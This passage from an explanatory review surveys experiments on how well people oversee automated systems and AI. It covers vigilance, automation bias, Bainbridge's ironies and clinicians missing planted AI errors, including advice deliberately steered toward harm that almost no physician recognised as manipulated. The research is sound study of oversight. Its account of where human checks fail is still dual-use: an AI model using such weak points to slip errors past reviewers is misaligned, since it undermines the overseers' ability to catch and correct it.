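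Most remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two of them search together. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, which is consistent with people becoming more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that sensitivity was no higher when known targets were planted among the cases than when two people screened each case.

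Work from 2026 confirms the low-prevalence effect but complicates its explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are all susceptible. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This supports inattention, the third explanation of the vigilance decrement, over a deliberate change of standard. However, because the researchers could not assign mind wandering as they did prevalence, its link to misses is less certain than the effect of rarity. Ten per cent is also a high error rate for a good AI system, and people might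 behave differently when searching for something rarer.

### Aids that are usually right

The observers in these experiments had no machine to do the job for them. Giving them one changes the task, because they can rely on it instead of looking for themselves.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

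After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this *complacency*, meaning that people check a system less than its failures warrant because it has been reliable. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so unchanging performance, and not only good performance, may contribute to the problem. When people only had to monitor the routine, without also steering and managing fuel, they detected failures very efficiently whatever its reliability.

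That last result suggests that people divided their attention between tasks and gave less of it to the one that seemed under control. This is not always a mistake. Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, argued that researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures alone, because even someone who checks a reliable instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Researchers would also have to show that people checked less often than the failure rate and the seriousness of a miss justified. The experiment shows that a steady record made people worse at catching failures, but it doesn't establish how much checking would have been right.

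An overseer with other duties may neglect the monitoring. Designers may not solve the problem by removing those duties, because Mackworth's results suggest that an overseer who only monitors will tire of it within half an hour.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a radiologist misses a bleed that the software had not flagged. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software wrongly flagged one.

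Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each did eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6.

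Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of those events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. The next table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly, calculated from these results, and the score of a hypothetical student who followed every instruction from the aid and did nothing else.

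| Events | Always following the aid | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 0 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total (100) | 88 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, so a buyer could reasonably prefer the automated system. But they beat the aid itself by less than one event in a hundred. They rescued 5.6 of its 12 failures and mishandled 5 of the events it had announced correctly. As human oversight this was close to worthless, even though the students had gauges that never failed to check against. (The 3 per cent figure slightly flatters the unaided students, because for silent events the experimenters counted any response as a success, including the wrong button.)

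On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time. In fact it announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were correct. So low confidence in a system doesn't guarantee that people will check it. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with errors of commission was 0.66. Students who thought a larger share of its instructions were wrong made fewer errors. These are correlations within one group, though, and students who caught more of the wrong instructions would naturally have estimated that there were more of them.

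In a second experiment, Skitka tested some ordinary safeguards on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they made 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, each out of a possible 6. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a difference. Telling students that they must verify the instructions did not reliably help either. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. That difference makes sense, because when the aid is silent, people have no instruction to prompt them to check anything.

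The failure of the second crew member matters to organisations that respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. If two people each independently miss 40 per cent of errors, together they should miss only 16 per cent. They will miss more if each assumes the other is looking, or if both rely on the same machine. The second person in this experiment also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a reviewer with nothing else to do may perform better than these results suggest.

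Professional pilots are also susceptible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking people how they would check a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing them when it fails.

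### Looking at the problem without stopping it

Later driving experiments show how little it can help to make sure that people look at the right thing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

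The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility to some participants, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and his colleagues argue that these drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

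In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the cue was available and the drivers probably detected it, but they drew the wrong conclusion about who had to respond. Experiments with automated aids in other settings have traced errors of commission to a similar mix of causes. People may check incompletely, check but discount the evidence against the machine, or look at that evidence without taking it in. A system that tracks an overseer's gaze or logs which images she opens can detect only incomplete checking.

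*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies that disagree about whether partly automated cars change drivers' workload and about how much more drivers look away from the road. This disagreement does not affect the test-track result, because those drivers crashed while looking at the object.

The drivers had a few seconds to act, but people who oversee decisions about job applicants or loans can usually take longer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such people correct a biased system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

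The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

This failure differs from that of the student who obeys a false instruction with a correct gauge in view. A biased recommendation to reject one applicant may look reasonable because the applicant has weaknesses that would justify it. The bias appears only when someone compares how the system treats many similar applicants from different groups. The professionals reviewed cases one at a time, so they had little chance of seeing it. The experiment is good evidence that case-by-case review does not remove this sort of bias,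 but weaker evidence about how the same professionals would do if they had a table of acceptance rates for men and women.

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues showed that people are no better at noticing a pattern over time. Both results come from experiments with recent forms of AI advice. Like the older work on automation, they suggest that people who depend on a machine for individual answers get little practice in judging the machine as a whole.

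### Bainbridge's ironies and their test

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why these problems may grow as machines improve. She wrote about industrial process control, where designers tended to regard the operator as unreliable and to automate as much of the job as they could. This left the operator with the tasks that designers could not automate and two new ones, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

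Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both. On monitoring, she cited Mackworth's finding that people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could alert the operator to trouble, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. The difficulty is deeper when the computer decides better or faster than the operator, or considers more variables. The company installed the computer because it outperforms the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether it is deciding correctly. The operator can at best check whether its decisions look acceptable.

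Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. Skills decline without use, and an operator who has only watched the plant understands its current state less well than one who has been controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive in the control room well before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. Operators have no such time in an emergency, which is also likely to be unusual and so demand more skill than normal operation. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

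Bainbridge gave an argument with examples but did not measure how quickly performance falls as automation increases. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tried to measure this by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage of work or extended to a later stage. The four stages, proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Onnasch's team called the expected pattern the "lumberjack" effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

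The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
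|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows support Bainbridge's argument. More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when people had to take over. The link between automation and workload was weak. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and improved in two.

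The contrast was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose actions themselves. They therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. They found no degree of automation low enough to avoid drawbacks, so they also reject the popular idea that a medium degree is best.

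This boundary, which designers often cite, deserves less confidence than a correlation of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same Berlin research group as the meta-analysis. The method also uses ranks, so even a tau of −1 shows only that performance got worse with each step, not by how much. A drop from 95 to 90 per cent would count the same as a drop from 95 to 30.

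In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues used "breakdown" to mean that the automation stopped working completely and people had to do the task by hand. This resembles a handover rather than the detection of a wrong but plausible output. They counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness of the situation, for which the overall result was weaker. The evidence that greater automation makes people worse at taking over is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at spotting bad outputs.

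The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. Most learned the task shortly before they did it, so they had little chance to lose skill in the way Bainbridge described, which happens over months or years to people who once did the work well. The experiments were also too short to create a long history of success. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes. If a real system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, someone who reviews 50 outputs a week meets an error about once a fortnight. She has far more time to become complacent than the students had, but she may also know the work much better and care more about the result. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

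Jamieson and Skraaning have a more fundamental objection. They doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, and they agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. On this view, adding more laboratory experiments to the meta-analysis would not help much, and researchers should instead study people in complex workplaces and draw design principles from what they observe.

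Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the predicted pattern did not appear. These operators work in crews, have years of training and follow procedures for many kinds of failure, any of which might protect them. But licensed operators are scarce, and experiments with few crews can easily miss a real effect. The result is a good reason not to assume that the laboratory pattern holds in every control room, but showing that it is absent would take larger experiments with professionals.

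## Experiments with clinicians given wrong AI advice

Most participants in the automation experiments were students with little practice at the task. Doctors have years of training, want to protect their patients and are legally responsible for what they sign. To test whether knowledge and motivation are enough to make someone a good overseer, researchers give clinicians advice that comes from an AI system, or is presented as if it does, and plant errors in it.

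Planted errors are far more common than errors should be in a good clinical system. In the experiments below on mammograms, heart sounds and written diagnostic cases, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. Because of the rare-target effect, the same clinicians might well catch a smaller share of errors in a working hospital. But they may also take more care with real patients, since a mistake in an experiment harms nobody.

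### Wrong labels on images and sounds

In the best-known early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but about a dozen of the remaining 40 were wrong.

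| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these images wrong. The size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only five radiologists in that group.

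Averages over right and wrong advice can hide how poorly clinicians do when the advice is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 physicians judged 900 breast lesions on ultrasound, with and without an AI's opinion. With the AI, their ability to rank cancers as more suspicious than harmless lesions rose from 0.83 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the physicians also rose, from 0.54 to 0.68. If they agreed more because they all leaned towards the AI's advice, a second reader offers less protection when that advice is wrong.

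In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, half of the participants also gave an answer before they saw the AI's, so their answers before and after can be compared. For each sound, participants heard the recording, saw two visual displays and chose between normal and abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block of ten sounds to 0 in the last.

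In the first block, the AI misclassified one of the ten sounds. Participants classified 81 per cent correctly, so they would have done better by accepting all of its recommendations. They got 1.85 sounds wrong on average, and at most one of those mistakes could have come from accepting the AI's error, so they must have rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct recommendations.

In the last block, participants classified 58 per cent of cases correctly. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they also caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors. Guessing would have caught 50 per cent, and anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the opposite answer each time.

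As with the mammograms, individual scores varied much more once the AI failed than while it was reliable. Their standard deviation was 11 percentage points in the first block, about what chance alone would produce with ten sounds per person, and 25 points in the last block, where chance would account for about 16. A hospital could not have identified the better overseers from their first-block results.

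The researchers expected people to resist bad advice better if they first committed to an answer of their own, a form of cognitive forcing. They asked half of the participants to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and then let them revise their answer. This did not help, and in the last block these participants classified 52 per cent of the sounds correctly, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

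Comparing participants' first and final answers shows that the AI's advice misled some of them. The accuracy of their first answers, given before they saw the advice, did not fall significantly over the four blocks. But in the last block their final answers were less accurate than their first answers on the same recordings, so some participants must have changed correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation.

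Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, even though every participant completed the blocks in the same order, because the unassisted answers stayed stable. The study has other limits. The AI went from good to useless within 40 sounds, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a display from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so that block's results reflect two changes. Participants had only the recording and a few basic facts about the patient. A doctor at the bedside could also consider symptoms and vital signs, but would have less time and more distractions.

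### Wrong diagnoses and treatment advice

Unlike a system that only labels heart sounds, a language model can give reasons for the diagnosis it suggests, and those reasons may sound convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

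Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

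These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the flawed group's cases contained no error. If that group did as well as the other on its three sound cases, it must have put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62 per cent of its three flawed cases, a drop of nearly 30 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

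Flawed treatment advice had a greater effect in a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, which Hudes summarises in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was sound.

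Advice designed to cause harm is a severe test, because an AI's ordinary mistakes may be less persuasive or may immediately look odd to a specialist. The result is more directly relevant to sabotage, such as an attacker tampering with a hospital's software, than to the errors an overseer usually sees.

Both comparisons are between bad advice and good advice. The difference in performance therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, and it doesn't show how the same physicians would have performed alone. The heart-sound experiment also recorded unassisted answers, so the two effects can be measured separately.

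### Wrong sentences in fluent text

Many doctors now have to check and sign drafts written by AI. A draft may contain one false statement among hundreds of correct ones, rather than a single answer for the doctor to accept or reject.

The most useful evidence, and the best result for clinicians in any of these experiments, comes from a trial with real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 children in a paediatric emergency department to discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

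The doctors removed 18 of the 22 additions (82 per cent) that the model had made without support in the child's record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27 per cent) that it had expanded wrongly. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 60 to 95 per cent for the additions and 11 to 50 per cent for the abbreviations, but they don't overlap. The same group of doctors checked the same set of drafts for both kinds of error.

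A plausible explanation is that the two errors look different to someone who has just treated the child. An unsupported addition describes something she doesn't remember, but a wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation she wrote, so she expects to see something there. For example, "CP" can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy. If she skims the draft and recognises the place where she wrote "CP", she may not read the words that have replaced it. Deleting a doubtful sentence is also easy, and a doctor might do it just to shorten the document, so the 82 per cent may include some errors that doctors removed without recognising them.

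Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the 16 wrong expansions that went uncorrected, but 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out serious errors in as many as 5 per cent of such documents.

The trial also shows why a hospital can't judge how well its doctors check drafts by how much they edit. Doctors in the trial changed 83 per cent of the drafts but missed nearly three quarters of the wrong expansions. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) analyses the changes that clinicians make to notes that AI drafts from their consultations. It finds that they often correct names, medication doses and details of tests, so they can evidently spot small factual errors in fluent text. Because the study doesn't count the errors that nobody corrected, though, it can't show what share of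 the errors clinicians catch.

Clinicians did much worse when the text concerned medicine in general. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) in medical information from the language model GPT-4o. They detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations, and 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, so the stakes may have felt unreal, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people will automatically check most carefully where an error would do most damage.

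Ashoo distinguishes three things a physician would have to check in such a text. She can easily look up whether a cited source exists and contains the claim. Deciding whether the model has interpreted the source correctly takes longer, since she may need to read, for instance, which patients a trial excluded. Judging whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient is harder still, because every statement may be defensible while the recommendation is wrong. Checking all three would require most of the work that the AI was supposed to save her.

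### Patterns across patients

The errors discussed so far were in individual cases, whereas the failure in the heart-sound experiment was drift. Few participants noticed it, and judging before seeing the AI's recommendation made no detectable difference. When asked directly about changes in the system, 8 of the 24 participants who judged first reported the decline, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the recommendation first. Judging first should have made the AI easier to monitor, since those participants recorded their own answers and could see each disagreement.

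If a doctor working alone classifies 75 per cent of sounds correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate on about 3 sounds in ten. She will disagree on 4 or 5 in ten if the AI is 60 per cent accurate, and on 7 or 8 if it is always wrong. She could notice this increase, but she couldn't tell from it alone whether she or the AI was at fault.

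A doctor who believes the claim that the AI is 96 per cent accurate has good reason to think she is the one who is wrong when they disagree. If she is right 75 per cent of the time, the AI is eight times as likely as she is to be right in a disagreement. Once the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent, she is three times as likely to be right. The sensible response to a disagreement therefore changes during the experiment from deferring to the AI to trusting her own judgment, but she would know this only if she had noticed the decline.

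The confidence ratings fit this account. Participants who judged first became less confident in their own initial answers over the blocks, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that this confidence was significantly lower by the third block, whereas trust in the AI was significantly lower only in the fourth. They suggest that the stated accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

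Confidence and trust fell by nearly the same amount overall, although one fell earlier. Across all participants, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. The researchers call their interpretation exploratory. Both ratings fell only a little, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the cue was available and participants may have detected it, since their trust fell slightly, but most misinterpreted it.

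The gap between rejecting individual bad recommendations and recognising the pattern was even wider in the neurocritical-care preprint. When the advice pointed towards a harmful decision, physicians avoided it about half of the time, but according to Hudes only 2 of the 225 detected that somebody had manipulated the advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation as a simple mistake, without suspecting manipulation, protects her own patient but gives the hospital no reason to review the other cases the system has advised on.

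Clinicians might learn about an AI's failures if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with a rare, invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because both groups responded to the drug in the same way. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone.

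| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, as judged afterwards (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients, as judged afterwards (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
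| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels when they chose whom to treat, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the first experiment, following the labels meant withholding the drug from many patients it would have helped.

The physicians' own decisions also made the labels look correct. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates programmed into the experiment, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right. To discover the error, she would have to compare recovery rates among only the patients she had treated, which were 70 per cent for both labels.

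Even that comparison is unreliable for one person. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more between their recovery rates about one time in six. So a physician who began by trusting the labels, as people might reasonably do if nobody had told them the system was untested, saw no decisive evidence against them. The first experiment shows that clinicians don't easily unlearn a wrong classification from their own patients, but part of the reason is that 30 patients in each group provide little evidence. A hospital that pooled the outcomes of several thousand patients could find out whether the labels were wrong, provided its doctors had treated enough patients in each group.

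The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. On average, they treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70 per cent of each group recovered. With that recovery rate among untreated patients, no drug could raise the rate by more than 30 points, but the physicians gave this one ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have been reporting that figure without considering how untreated patients did.

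Neither experiment included a group of physicians who saw no labels or a group who saw labels from a human expert, so the results can't show that the AI's authority was responsible. Physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was did not predict how much of the drug they gave. In 2025, the same team had found a similar pattern among anonymous internet users without presenting the labels as an AI's. The problem may therefore come from classification in general. If so, AI makes it more pressing mainly because software can attach the same wrong label to patients in every hospital that uses it.

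### What the clinician can check against

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can only be ranked roughly. The next table shows the results alongside what the clinician had available to check the AI's output.

| What was wrong | How often clinicians noticed or resisted it | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions to a discharge summary | 82% removed | The patient's record and their own memory of the patient |
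| Labels on heart sounds, in the block where all were wrong | 58% rejected | Their own hearing |
| Treatment advice steered towards harm | 51% of decisions not harmful | A written case and their medical knowledge |
| Suggested categories for mammograms | 20 to 45% rated correctly | The image |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly in a discharge summary | 27% corrected | The patient's record |
| False statements in general medical information | 16% detected | Their medical knowledge |
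| The decline of the heart-sound AI | 12.5% unprompted, 37.5% when asked | Their memory of earlier disagreements |
| Deliberate manipulation of treatment advice | 1% detected | Their impression of several cases |

Clinicians did badly at both pattern-recognition tasks. But the results for fluent text alone range from 16 to 82 per cent, nearly as wide as the range of the whole table, so they do not show that people are generally better or worse at catching errors in text than in images. The clinicians who did best already knew the answer because they had examined the child themselves. Those who had to interpret an ambiguous image or sound had weaker grounds for contradicting the AI.

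This suggests that the same doctor could oversee one function of an AI product well and another poorly. She might reliably remove invented findings from a discharge summary but miss invented facts in the same product's summary of recent research. It also suggests that an organisation could lose good oversight by reassigning it. If a hospital had a central team sign the discharge summaries to save time, the team could check them only against the record, not against memories of the patient.

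The wrong abbreviations are an exception, since the doctors had the information they needed in the record and their own memory but still missed most of them. Nothing prompted them to use it. If the model expands an abbreviation wrongly every time, pooling documents could make the error easier to find. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the AI's unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. That comparison alone would only identify the text that doctors left unchanged, so somebody would still have to check a sample of it against the patients' records.

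### Whether expertise protects

Experience partly protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings rose with experience, from 20 to 45 per cent. Signal detection theory would predict this if experts extract more evidence from an image and so have a stronger reason to disagree.

Experience made no clear difference in the heart-sound experiment, and the conclusions held after the researchers adjusted for professional experience and self-rated skill. But only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, and 18 were final-year students. About a tenth were cardiologists, and participants rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average. An anaesthetist with 20 years of experience may be no better than a student at hearing a faint murmur. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what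 a specialist in heart sounds would do.

The evidence that medical expertise helps with patterns is weaker still. The physicians in the two drug experiments had practised for 13 and 11 years on average, and they made the same mistakes as the internet users in the earlier version. The experiments used an invented disease so that the physicians' knowledge of real ones could not help them. With a familiar drug, a doctor might know enough about its usual effects to doubt the labels.

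Training in the use of AI is a different kind of expertise, and hospitals can provide it quickly. In the trial of 44 physicians, every participant had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, and they were still far from immune to automation bias. The trial can't show whether the course reduced that bias, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Ashoo reads it as showing that the training made no difference, but the physicians might have been misled even more often without it.

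Vinas and colleagues raise the possibility that some medical training makes it harder to notice that a classification is wrong. Most physicians learn to follow established guidelines and not to overrule them because of a few of their own patients. This is usually wise, since a guideline rests on far more cases than one doctor sees, but it also discourages them from treating their own patients' outcomes as evidence against the system. Physicians with clinical research experience might be quicker to ask how untreated patients fared. Researchers could test this by giving the same 60 patients to physicians with and without such experience.

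## Experiments with explanations and other aids to error detection

The clinicians who caught the most errors had something reliable to check the AI's output against. Designers try to help every overseer detect errors by adding explanations or confidence scores, or by making people think before they can agree. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explainability and clear communication of uncertainty. An aid may raise an overseer's sensitivity, or it may only shift her criterion, so that she objects more often or less often to both wrong and right outputs.

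Most experiments report accuracy, the share of cases people decide correctly. Accuracy can't separate a change in how well people recognise errors from a change in how readily they object. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5, where d′ measures how well she tells errors from correct decisions. If a new interface only makes her readier to object, her accuracy may change even though her d′ stays the same.

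| | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy if half the outputs are wrong | Accuracy if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface (c = 0.5) | 60% | 11% | 75% | 88% |
| New interface (c = −0.5) | 89% | 40% | 75% | 61% |

Suppose a new interface makes a reviewer more likely to reject outputs, by the same number of percentage points whether they are right or wrong. If half the outputs in an experiment are wrong, her accuracy will not change, but a researcher who counts only the errors she catches will report a great success. In a job where 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the interface makes her much less accurate, because most of the extra outputs she rejects are right. An experiment on an aid therefore has to record how people respond to wrong outputs and to right ones, and report the two separately.

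### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on whether seeing a model's workings helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predicted price, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

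The experiment's apartment-pricing formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the formula, including the amount it added per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

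Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The difference had also disappeared in an earlier experiment in which people estimated every price before they saw the model.

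The researchers attached the message only to the two apartments that the model badly overpriced, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a good answer because a message had flagged it. A real system would have to find the unusual cases itself, and would also flag some that it had handled correctly. The message looks useful and easy to add, but the experiment doesn't establish that such messages raise sensitivity.

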